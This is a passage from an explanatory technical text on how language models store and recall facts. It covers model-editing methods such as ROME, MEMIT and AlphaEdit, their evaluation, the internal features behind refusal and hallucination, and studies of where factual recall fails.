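The simple update also changes the mother tongue the model recalls for Kohl, because his key overlaps with Merkel's. ROME's update doesn't change it, because (1, −0.75) · (0.6, 0.8) = 0.

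Real layers store far more keys than they have dimensions, so no direction avoids them all. ROME can only minimise the total disturbance. Nobody has a list of the stored keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. An edit can therefore damage facts that the sample represents poorly. In the example, a third politician with the key (0.8, −0.6), whom C leaves out, would go from (0.5, 0) to (−0.75, 1.25), and so from German to French.

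### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME writes one fact at a time, and applying it thousands of times in a row ruins the model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* introduced MEMIT, which writes all the new facts together. It drops the strict requirement that each new key retrieve exactly its new value, and instead minimises the total squared error over old and new facts. The solution is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

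Here Δ is the change to W, K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, and R holds the difference between each new value and the layer's current output. C₀ plays the role of C, multiplied by a weight that sets how strongly the update protects existing facts. If old and new facts count equally in the example, Merkel's output becomes (0.5, 0.5), a tie between German and French, because the update also protects her old fact.

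MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, which keeps the change to each layer small. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8. It first computes a target vector for the subject's last token after layer 8, then edits the layers from the bottom up. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change needed to reach the target, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each step, because changing one layer alters the input to the next.

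After MEMIT inserted 10,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, into GPT-J, the model gave the intended answer to 96.7 percent of the questions and 89.7 percent of their paraphrases. After ROME inserted the same facts one after another, the model gave the intended answer to only 21.0 percent of the questions and 19.6 percent of the paraphrases, less than the unedited model's 26.4 and 25.8 percent.

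MEMIT still has to trade new facts against old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove this trade-off. They collected the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and looked for directions at right angles to all of them, which make up the null space. A projection matrix P keeps only the part of an update that lies in those directions, so that

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

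and the layer returns exactly what it did before for every protected key. In the example, protecting Kohl leaves only the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is the direction ROME found. AlphaEdit computes P once, and adds a term that protects facts from earlier edits.

In practice the protection is approximate. With 100,000 real keys, almost no direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, a measure of how heavily the keys use it, is below 0.01. Even so, the method did much better than MEMIT when edits arrived in many small batches. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more likely than the old one for 98.9 percent of facts, compared with 65.7 percent for MEMIT.

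### How researchers score an edit

CounterFact has three main scores. Suppose an edit changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine.

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model finds the new answer more likely than the old one on the edited prompt.
- Generalisation applies the same test to paraphrases of the prompt.
- Specificity uses neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is true, such as other physicists. It is the share of their prompts on which the model still prefers the old answer.

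A model that ranked the two answers at random would score 50 percent on all three, so an efficacy near 50 percent after an edit means the edit failed. The table gives results for 7,500 separate edits to the 48-layer GPT-2. Constrained fine-tuning trains one layer on the new fact but limits how much each weight can change.

| | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
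| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning changed many neighbouring facts, and constrained fine-tuning often changed the answer only for the exact wording it had trained on. ROME largely avoided both problems. Its edits were still weaker on paraphrases than these scores suggest, since the new answer was more probable than the old one by an average of 98 percentage points on the edited prompt but only 63 on paraphrases. Fifteen volunteers who compared texts written by the edited models chose ROME's as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as they chose constrained fine-tuning's, but they found ROME's somewhat less fluent.

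### Side effects that the scores miss

Specificity is the least reliable of the three scores. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an edit that moves Watts Humphrey from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The test then checks the model's answer for Mike, who also works in Illinois, but compares only those two institutes. If the edited model now places Mike at Stanford but still ranks the Illinois institute above the Massachusetts one, the test counts his workplace as preserved.

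On zsRE, researchers usually compare the edited model's answers with the dataset's own, which creates a different problem. Liu and colleagues asked an unedited Llama 3 8B 2,000 of these questions, and its answers matched the dataset's on only about a third. On the rest, the model still got 37.6 percent of the answer tokens right by the usual score. This happens because the scoring procedure supplies the correct earlier tokens, so after "Massachusetts" a model can guess "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

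Their alternative compares the edited model with the original. One version checks how often the most likely next token after an unrelated prompt stays the same. The researchers inserted 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama 3 with MEMIT and varied the weight given to protecting old facts across a 10,000-fold range. Specificity stayed between 87 and 90 percent, but the share of prompts with an unchanged top token fell from 95 percent under the strongest protection to 74 percent under the weakest.

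The new measure also changes how methods compare. AlphaEdit and MEMIT had almost the same specificity when they inserted all 2,000 facts at once, 87.2 and 87.7 percent, but AlphaEdit preserved the top token on 71 percent of prompts and MEMIT on 77 percent. The gap was wider on zsRE, at 33 percent for AlphaEdit and 46 percent for MEMIT. Across ten methods, the rankings based on the old specificity scores were nearly unrelated between the two datasets, while those based on the new measures were similar.

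The new measure probably overstates the loss of knowledge, because the top token also changes when the model starts the same answer with a different word. It still shows that an edit can substantially change a model's behaviour on unrelated prompts while the standard score barely moves.

### Traced layers do not predict where edits work

On average, edits work best roughly in the region that causal tracing identifies. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different places in GPT-2, edits generalised best at the subject's last token and around layer 18, inside that region. They took this as support for their account of how the model stores facts.

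*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested the connection fact by fact. If tracing shows where a particular fact is stored, ROME should work better on that fact at layers with a large tracing effect. The researchers took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible rise in probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

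where P is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit GPT-J, but edits to those layers still succeeded. ROME's average rewrite score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last. Facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit at layer 6 (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the two were almost unrelated. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained.

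| Used to predict the rewrite score | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Tracing explained 0.1 percentage points more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer alone. ROME succeeds so often that there is little variation to explain, which could hide a real connection between tracing and editing success. But the result held for paraphrases and neighbouring facts, for zsRE, for GPT-2 and for a different way of locating facts.

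It also largely held when the researchers changed the task. Besides replacing a true answer such as "Spain" with "Sweden", they tried four variants:

- restoring whatever answer the model gave when noise hid the subject
- making "Spain" less likely
- making "Spain" more likely
- making the model answer "Spain" even when noise hid the subject

Across these tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation in editing success on average. Adding the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 percentage points, even though much of the variation was still unexplained. Tracing results were most clearly related to editing success in the last variant, which uses the same noisy input as causal tracing. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

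They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. This puzzled them because swapping a model's layers usually breaks it, which implies that it should matter where information enters the residual stream. They also conclude that finding where activations carry information about a fact, as tracing does, is a different task from finding where a change to the weights can alter the answer.

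Later findings make the result less surprising. The alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found suggest that a single layer may not be especially important. The traced layer also changes with the prompt's wording. When Park and Jo measured editing success directly in left-to-right and diffusion models, the best layers to edit partly overlapped with the traced region.

A simpler explanation is that ROME's second step uses gradient descent to search for any vector that makes the later layers produce the new answer, and such a vector can exist at a layer that never held the old answer.

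### Implied facts, rules and longer answers

An edit should also change whatever follows from the new fact. If a model is edited to reflect Lionel Messi's move from FC Barcelona to Inter Miami, its answers about which league and country he plays in should change too. Cohen and colleagues call these consequences ripple effects, and in 2023 tests they found that editing methods often fail to produce them.

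This is probably because ROME optimises the new value only for the prompt about Messi's club, so nothing requires his league to change too. Facts about Inter Miami have a different key, and the update is designed to leave the values for other keys unchanged. Even the same fact in reverse needs its own edit. Meng and colleagues had to change "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

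Some consequences of an edit do appear in the model's output, but the model may invent them. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and had invented the first vaccine. These claims fit the edit but were not part of it.

Rules are harder to edit than single facts because they take several forms. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one edit changes the geometric mean of two numbers from √(a × b) to √(a + b). After the edit, the model should state the new formula, describe it in words and apply it, giving 5 for 16 and 9. In causal tracing of 200 such rules in GPT-J, the effects were largest in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions, and in layers 13 to 15 for worked examples. In three newer models, the effects for formulas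 and descriptions also peaked in earlier layers than those for worked examples.

Wang and colleagues therefore made one edit in early layers for the formula and description, and another in middle layers for the examples. Averaged over four models, this beat the best existing method by 50 percentage points on consistency across the three forms and by 14 points on correct use of the rule in examples. The existing methods edited each form separately, while the new one changed formulas and descriptions together, so the comparison doesn't show that tracing picked the right layers. The later peak for examples may also reflect the arithmetic they require rather than a second copy of the rule.

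Park and Jo adapted MEMIT to masked diffusion models and optimised each edit with the whole answer masked. The edits worked well for short answers but often failed for answers of several tokens, because the model had to continue from partly completed answers, which the optimisation had not included. Adding these partial answers to the optimisation fixed much of the problem.

### Thousands of edits, one after another

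Facts keep changing, so an editing method would be most useful if people could apply it repeatedly to the same model. Early methods did not allow this. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT one fact at a time and found that each model gradually lost earlier edits and unrelated facts, then broke down abruptly. Models edited with MEMIT lost about a third as many edited facts as those edited with ROME.

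AlphaEdit delayed the damage. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced its main scores at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 (48 layers) | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
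| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

At 5,000 edits, all four models chose between the old and new answers no better than chance. GPT-J's recovery is strange because the edits accumulate and nothing in the method should repair the model. Suresh and Hariharan say the recovery could be an evaluation error.

Llama 3 8B also lost general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 after 10,000 edits, and it became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Edited models sometimes wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, when their efficacy was nearly perfect. A fault in the published code may be the cause. Efficacy can't detect incoherent text because it only compares the probabilities of two answers.

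Newer methods keep working through more edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tested two of them, UltraEdit and RLEdit, over 20,000 edits in 200 steps. Both depend on a normalisation step, and removing it made performance collapse immediately. With the step in place, early edits made later ones more stable. But a long run of successful edits doesn't guarantee that the rest of the model is intact. When Liu and colleagues used RLEdit to insert 2,000 CounterFact facts at once, the model's top token stayed the same on fewer than 3 percent of unrelated prompts. That test may be unfair to a method designed for successive edits, but the result is a reason to measure side effects directly.

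Other recent methods aim to protect general ability or make edits generalise better. In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use transcoders to choose a small set of components to edit. They report that models kept their performance on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after 3,000 successive edits. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) replays old edits while adding new ones, and reports better generalisation with 5,000 accumulated edits.

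Whether facts are written all at once or in sequence matters more than how many there are. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that writing 10,000 facts in one batch still works, while leading methods do much worse when they receive the facts in sequence. The weights evidently have room for the new facts, but it is hard to add more without damaging those already there. Anyone who keeps a list of past edits may therefore do better to start again from the original model and write them all together.

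### Editing as evidence about storage

A successful edit shows that changing one set of weights is enough to change an answer. When the edit also works on paraphrases and leaves answers about similar subjects unchanged, it supports the idea that many prompts about Merkel use the same vector at the end of her name. A successful edit doesn't show that the old fact was stored in the edited layer, or that the edit removed it. "German" may still be available through other layers, and the new value may outweigh it.

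The best layers for writing a fact into a model also depend on the editing method. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B new facts by training small add-on matrices in only one part of the network. The model learned the facts best when the matrices were in late layers and poorly when they were in early layers, whereas ROME and MEMIT work best in early to middle layers. This disagreement suggests that an edit's success at a layer doesn't reveal where the model stores facts.

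Failed edits are just as hard to interpret. AlphaEdit's efficacy reached only 45 percent in Gemma 2, probably because that model rescales each MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. AlphaEdit's calculation assumes that a change to W_out reaches the stream unaltered, so the failure reflects a limitation of the method and is not evidence about where Gemma stores its facts.

The same uncertainty affects unlearning, which is meant to make a model forget. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that most methods suppress a model's answers and that none reliably removes the knowledge behind them.

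## How a model recognises what it knows and decides to answer

The recall process described so far produces an answer whether or not the model has stored one. If a prompt asks which sport an invented person plays, the word "sport" still raises the logits of many sports, and one of them ends up highest. Yet chatbots often reply that they don't know. Researchers have therefore looked for a signal inside the model that separates names it has facts about from names it doesn't, and tested whether that signal affects its decision to answer.

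### Features for known and unknown names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) tested two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, on basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. The models completed prompts such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". The researchers labelled a name as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest. These labels are rough, because a model can correctly guess an attribute of something it knows nothing about, or get the few tested attributes wrong for something it does know.

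They then applied sparse autoencoders to the vector at the last token of each name. Each feature's separation score is the share of known names that activate it minus the share of unknown names that do. For features that respond to unknown names, the subtraction is reversed. A feature active on 80 percent of known names and 10 percent of unknown ones would score 0.7. In the smaller model, the best scores rose through the early layers and levelled off around layer 9 of 26.

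To find features that work for any kind of name, the researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types, so one that separates known from unknown players well but does badly on songs ranks low. The top feature for unknown names responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan", the non-existent film "20 Angry Men" and the non-existent Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". Features of this kind were also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

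The autoencoders came from the base version of Gemma, which had only learned to predict text. The researchers tested whether the chat version uses the same features by steering it:

x_new = x + αd

Here x is the activation, d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. Steering the smaller model with the unknown-name feature raised its refusal rate on questions about unknown names to nearly 100 percent for all four types. It also made the model refuse to say where LeBron James was born. Steering with the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one case it made the model give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had declined to discuss.

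The steering vector was about twice as long as the activation it was added to, and adding such a large vector can have effects that the model's normal activations never produce. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, Ferrando and colleagues changed every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write in the direction of the unknown-name feature. Refusals fell sharply, which is better evidence that the chat model normally uses this direction when it declines to answer. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

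The same features also affect attribute extraction. Two of the heads that move attributes to the answer position, in layers 18 and 20 of the smaller model, attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known names, and steering with the known-name feature increased it. An unfamiliar name may therefore both make a refusal more likely and weaken attribute extraction, but the experiment doesn't show that weaker attention causes the refusal.

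### A refusal that is on by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, handles unfamiliar names. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked about Batkin's sport in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

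The graph for the apology contains a group of "can't answer" features. They receive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so they seem to be on by default. A group of unfamiliar-name features activates them further. This second group also seems to be on by default whenever a name appears, because it receives input from a feature for first names in general.

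When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. The model then answers basketball, partly because of what it has stored about Jordan and partly because the word "sport" makes sports in general more likely answers.

The researchers tested this account by strengthening and suppressing the features. Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made Haiku name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it produce words such as "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to cause a refusal, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they have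 found only part of the mechanism.

Attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. The graphs also take Haiku's attention patterns as given, so they can't show why a head attends to one name more than another. One difference Ferrando and colleagues found between known and unknown names in Gemma was how strongly heads attended to them.

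### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

When the researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, Haiku replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

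Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. They inhibited the "can't answer" features, and Haiku declined to answer once the researchers had suppressed the known-entity and known-answer features enough. None of the known-answer features was active for Batson, and switching them on made Haiku invent an answer.

The table uses made-up numbers to show how a weaker signal can still be enough. The model declines if the total is above zero.

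| Name in the question | Input from the chat format | Input from unfamiliar-name features | Input from known-entity and known-answer features | Total for "can't answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Michael Jordan | 2 | 0 | −6 | −4 |
| Andrej Karpathy | 2 | 0.5 | −3 | −0.5 |

Karpathy's name provides only half as much inhibition as Jordan's, but that still brings the total below zero. The total does not depend on whether the model has stored the title of one of his papers.

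The features in Gemma have the same limitation because of where they occur. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the relation comes after the title, so the vector at "Men" can't contain information about it. A feature at that token can indicate that the model has stored something about the film, but not that it has stored the director. The labels don't make this distinction either, since a film counts as known once the model gets any two attributes right.

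Familiarity is still a useful guide, because models usually store more about famous subjects. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* likewise found single neurons for popular entities more often than for obscure ones. But familiarity is misleading when the subject is famous and the requested fact is obscure, so Lindsey and colleagues doubt that these features amount to real self-knowledge. Haiku may only be making a plausible guess from the name about what it is likely to know.

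A signal about the particular fact would have to appear after the model has processed the whole question. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, at a token between the question and the answer. They used only questions that the model had tried to answer. The best feature separated wrong answers from right ones moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.73. Part of that separation may reflect how obscure the name is, because the questions covered both known and unknown names. In ordinary text, the feature responds to passages about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

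### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, began with right and wrong answers instead of known and unknown names. They sampled ten answers from a model to each question in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time without declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that contained the answer itself.

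The researchers measured each MLP neuron's contribution at those tokens, defined as the length of the vector the neuron adds divided by the length of the whole layer's output. They trained a linear classifier to detect wrong answers from these contributions, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the hallucination-associated neurons, or H-Neurons.

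The table shows how accurately these neurons identified wrong answers when the researchers sampled only one answer per question. BioASQ contains biomedical questions. The invented names include "volor pri octacap", supposedly a medicine.

| Model | Share of neurons | TriviaQA | BioASQ | Invented names | Invented names, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.035% | 78.4 | 75.5 | 91.1 | 80.9 |
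| Mistral Small 24B | 0.001% | 81.0 | 69.5 | 86.6 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.010% | 76.9 | 71.0 | 71.9 | 56.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.018% | 83.6 | 72.0 | 95.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002% | 70.1 | 66.0 | 43.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001% | 82.7 | 74.3 | 96.7 | 69.6 |

On TriviaQA, the selected neurons were 14 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the same number of random ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the selection contains only about ten neurons. Other neurons may also carry information about errors. When several neurons carry the same signal, the kind of penalty used to select them tends to keep one and drop the rest.

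The high scores for invented names also need careful interpretation. A truthful response to a question about a non-existent medicine has to decline or challenge the question, so the classifier may partly be separating answers from refusals, which is easier than separating true answers from false ones.

To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors between 0 and 3 and measured how often the model went along with four things:

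- a question with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers
- a passage containing false information
- a user who wrongly challenges a correct answer
- a harmful request

Compliance generally rose as the factor increased, and it changed more in the smaller models. The researchers conclude that H-Neurons represent a tendency to comply, and that inventing an answer is one form of compliance. The link to compliance is plausible. Multiplying activations by 3 could simply damage a model, and some of the curves rose and fell unevenly, but damage wouldn't easily explain why suppressing the neurons made models less compliant. It is less clear that the neurons cause ordinary factual errors, because none of the four tests measures how often a model invents an answer to a normal question. Gao and colleagues also caution that simply scaling the neurons isn't enough to control hallucination.

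The neurons probably arise in pretraining, the first stage of training, which teaches a model to predict text and rewards plausible guesses. The same classifiers, applied without retraining to the base version of each model, still predicted errors better than chance on all three datasets tested. For the Mistral models, the AUROC on TriviaQA was above 0.86. The neurons' weights also changed less than those of most other neurons when developers turned the base models into assistants. The signal therefore exists before chat training, but the researchers didn't test whether the neurons affect a base model's behaviour in the same way.

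### How far the three studies agree

All three studies suggest that part of the mechanism forms before chat training. Gemma's features came from its base model, and H-Neurons predict errors in base models. Haiku's refusal depends on the chat format, since the model answered "Pickleball" without it. The simplest reading is that pretraining teaches a model to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and chat training then links unfamiliar names to refusal.

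These features had different effects in Gemma and Haiku. In Gemma, strengthening the unknown-name feature almost always caused a refusal, while strengthening the known-name feature did little. In Haiku, the known-answer features had the clearer effect, and the unfamiliar-name features could not produce a refusal for Michael Jordan. The results don't contradict each other, because the two teams used different tools and changed the models at different points, but they show that the features in one model are not simply counterparts of those in the other.

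H-Neurons are probably a different mechanism. Gao and colleagues measured them while the model was already writing its answer, so they may respond to the consequences of a guess instead of influencing the decision to guess. Results for Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in both studies, also suggest that the mechanisms differ. Ferrando and colleagues found features in that model that separate known names from unknown ones, but its H-Neurons did worse than random neurons at detecting answers about invented names. Nobody has yet shown that H-Neurons affect the known-answer or "can't answer" features, or vice versa.

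### Models that answer by default

Refusal is not the default in every chat model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked three small models 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after their training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 questions, all about later events. It answered all 153 questions about obscure facts and got about two-thirds wrong. For instance, it confidently named the wrong winner of the 1968 Academy Award for Best Actor.

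Kazei concludes that Qwen answers by default and refuses when something in the question, such as a recent year, suggests the answer is too new. A search through 32,768 autoencoder features found several that mark refusals but none that marks invented answers. This is only weak evidence that no such feature exists, because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the activations.

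Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5 percent of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly, compared with about a third for Qwen. Kazei attributes the difference to post-training, since the developers of Llama 3 taught it to refuse questions that it had confidently answered wrongly. The explanation is an inference from the models' behaviour, because Llama invented too few answers in the experiment for a clear test of its internal mechanism.

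Kazei also steered Qwen just before it wrote its first token. When pushed towards refusal on 30 questions it had answered wrongly, Qwen started nearly all its replies with words such as "As", the usual opening of "As of my knowledge cutoff". But only 30 percent of the replies were refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing its activations, had about the same effect. The opposite push turned most refusals into wrong answers and left nearly all correct answers intact. The direction therefore controls how the reply begins, and removing a refusal doesn't reveal a fact the model had stored but not stated.

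The result also affects how to read the near-total refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Ferrando and colleagues detected refusals by searching for common phrases, so they could have counted replies as refusals even if they began with such a phrase and then answered anyway. In the same model, Kazei's steering turned 87 percent of wrong answers into complete refusals when the push was many times larger than the activations. With a more realistic push, no larger than the activations, the figure was only 30 to 40 percent, though still above the 3 to 20 percent for random directions.

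### A late push to abstain

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined how the decision develops from layer to layer in ten chat models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion weights. They compared two logits just before the reply begins:

margin = highest logit among tokens that start an answer − highest logit among tokens that start an "I don't know"

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin's sign matched what the model did next in 97.6 percent of cases. On questions with no answer, the margin was still positive 27 percent of the time on average, ranging from 11 percent for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to 41 percent for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

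The researchers split the margin into contributions from individual attention heads and MLP layers. Contributions in favour of answering built up over the first 80 percent of a model's layers, whether or not it ended up answering. When the model abstained, the total then dropped sharply. When it answered an unanswerable question, the total kept rising until about 90 percent of the way through, then dropped too little for the model to abstain. Amplifying abstention-promoting components up to threefold reduced unsupported answers from 30 to 20 percent but raised unnecessary refusals from 32 to 42 percent.

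This order is compatible with the account of Haiku, even though refusal there is on from the start. The layer-by-layer totals come from direct logit attribution, which would miss a "can't answer" feature that is active in the middle layers and affects the final logits only through later layers.

Removing the components labelled as promoting answers nevertheless caused many more switches from abstaining to answering than the reverse, 31.7 against 3.4 percent. The selection method favours components that contribute more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so removing them made the models worse at telling the two apart.

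Two of the three datasets also depend on information in the prompt, such as a passage that leaves out the answer, and the third consists of questions with no definitive answer. The study deliberately excludes wrong answers to questions that have a definitive answer, so it doesn't cover cases like Karpathy's, in which the model recognises the subject but fails to produce the fact.

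## Where recall of a single fact fails

Suppose a model gives Angela Merkel's birthplace as Berlin instead of Hamburg. Training may never have stored her birthplace in the weights, or the weights may store it but this particular question may not retrieve it. The model may also compute some evidence for "Hamburg" and still give "Berlin" a higher logit. The wrong answer looks the same in each case, so researchers have to look inside the model, or ask for the fact in other ways, to find out where recall failed.

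### Early and late failures

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, sorted errors by the stage of recall where they arise. They gave Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J about 80,000 prompts such as "The capital city of France is". They applied the logit lens to each MLP layer's output at the subject's last token and recorded the correct answer's highest rank in any layer.

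If the right answer never reached the top 1 percent of the vocabulary (320 tokens in Llama 2), the error was classed as a knowledge enrichment hallucination, because the early layers had not supplied the attribute. If it did, the error was classed as an answer extraction hallucination, because the later attention layers had failed to select the answer. Knowledge enrichment hallucinations made up 22 percent of Llama 2's errors, 30 percent of Pythia's and 67 percent of GPT-J's. When the models answered correctly, the right answer nearly always reached the top 1 percent.

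To test whether these stages cause the errors, the researchers added noise to the subject's token vectors and kept the noise samples that made the model favour the right answer. They then swapped individual activations between the original and noisy runs. The outputs of lower MLP layers at the subject had the largest effect in early failures, while the outputs of upper attention layers just before the answer had the largest effect in late failures.

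The two kinds of error also differ in ways that don't depend on the logit lens. The table gives averages over the three models. Association is the dot product of the subject's and answer's input vectors, and entropy measures how widely the model spreads its prediction.

| | Early failures | Late failures |
|---|---|---|
| Association of subject with right answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association of subject with wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
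| Noise samples that left the wrong answer ahead | 86% | 45% |
| Entropy of the prediction | 4.54 | 4.76 |

Early failures tend to involve obscure subjects and can produce nonsense, as when a model completes "Mountain City Four was formed in" with "December". In late failures, the subject is strongly associated with both the right and wrong answers, but more strongly with the wrong one. Late failures are also easier to overturn with noise. Yu and colleagues write that models are less certain in early failures, but the entropy they report is slightly higher in late failures.

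The 1 percent cut-off is a loose test because the right answer can pass it at any layer, and a common answer such as "France" might rank among the top few hundred tokens for many subjects, whether or not the model has stored the fact. Some apparent late failures could therefore be missing facts. The logit lens also works better on some models and layers than others, so GPT-J's high share of early failures may not mean, as the researchers suggest, that it knows less.

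Fine-tuning that targeted both stages gives the account modest support. It trained the models to promote the right answer in MLP outputs and to favour it over the wrong one in attention outputs. On reworded questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, this method corrected 44 to 48 percent of earlier errors, compared with 34 to 42 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. But both methods supply the right answers during training, so the result can't show which facts the models had already stored.

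### Facts the weights don't hold

An early failure could mean that the weights lack the fact or that the early layers failed to look it up. Calderon and colleagues tried to separate these cases using only the models' answers, which let them include commercial models whose weights are secret. They sampled eight answers to each question and graded the question by the share that were right:

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

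A model passes a question if g(q) is above 0.5. It counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of the two passage-based tasks, and as knowing the fact if it passes all four stand-alone questions.

These tests covered 13 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model neither encoded nor knew fell from 85 percent with 1 billion weights to 23 percent with 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded nearly all the facts, so missing knowledge explains few of their errors. It probably explains far more of the errors in the small models that most interpretability studies use.

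"Encoded" describes how a model behaves under these conditions, not where or how its weights hold the fact. The passages, typically about 100 words long, may still help a model guess, even though Calderon and colleagues did not let models reason before answering. The tests can also miss stored facts. When models could reason first, they correctly answered the questions for roughly 5 to 20 percent of the facts classed as not encoded, either because they inferred the answers or because the tests had missed facts they had stored.

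The high encoding rates also cover only facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour when they choose training text. We can infer little from them about facts like Adam Kalai's birthday, which may appear on only a few web pages.

Simhi and colleagues use a simpler test of ignorance, assuming that a model lacks a fact if it gets the question wrong in all six attempts. They compared these errors with retrieval failures they had induced by changing the prompt. Instructing the model to be factual and precise despite any problems in the text corrected 9 to 51 percent of the induced errors, but only 1 to 3 percent of those they attributed to ignorance. A better prompt therefore rarely helps when a model has failed every time, although six failures can't prove that the fact is missing.

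### Facts the model stores but doesn't recall

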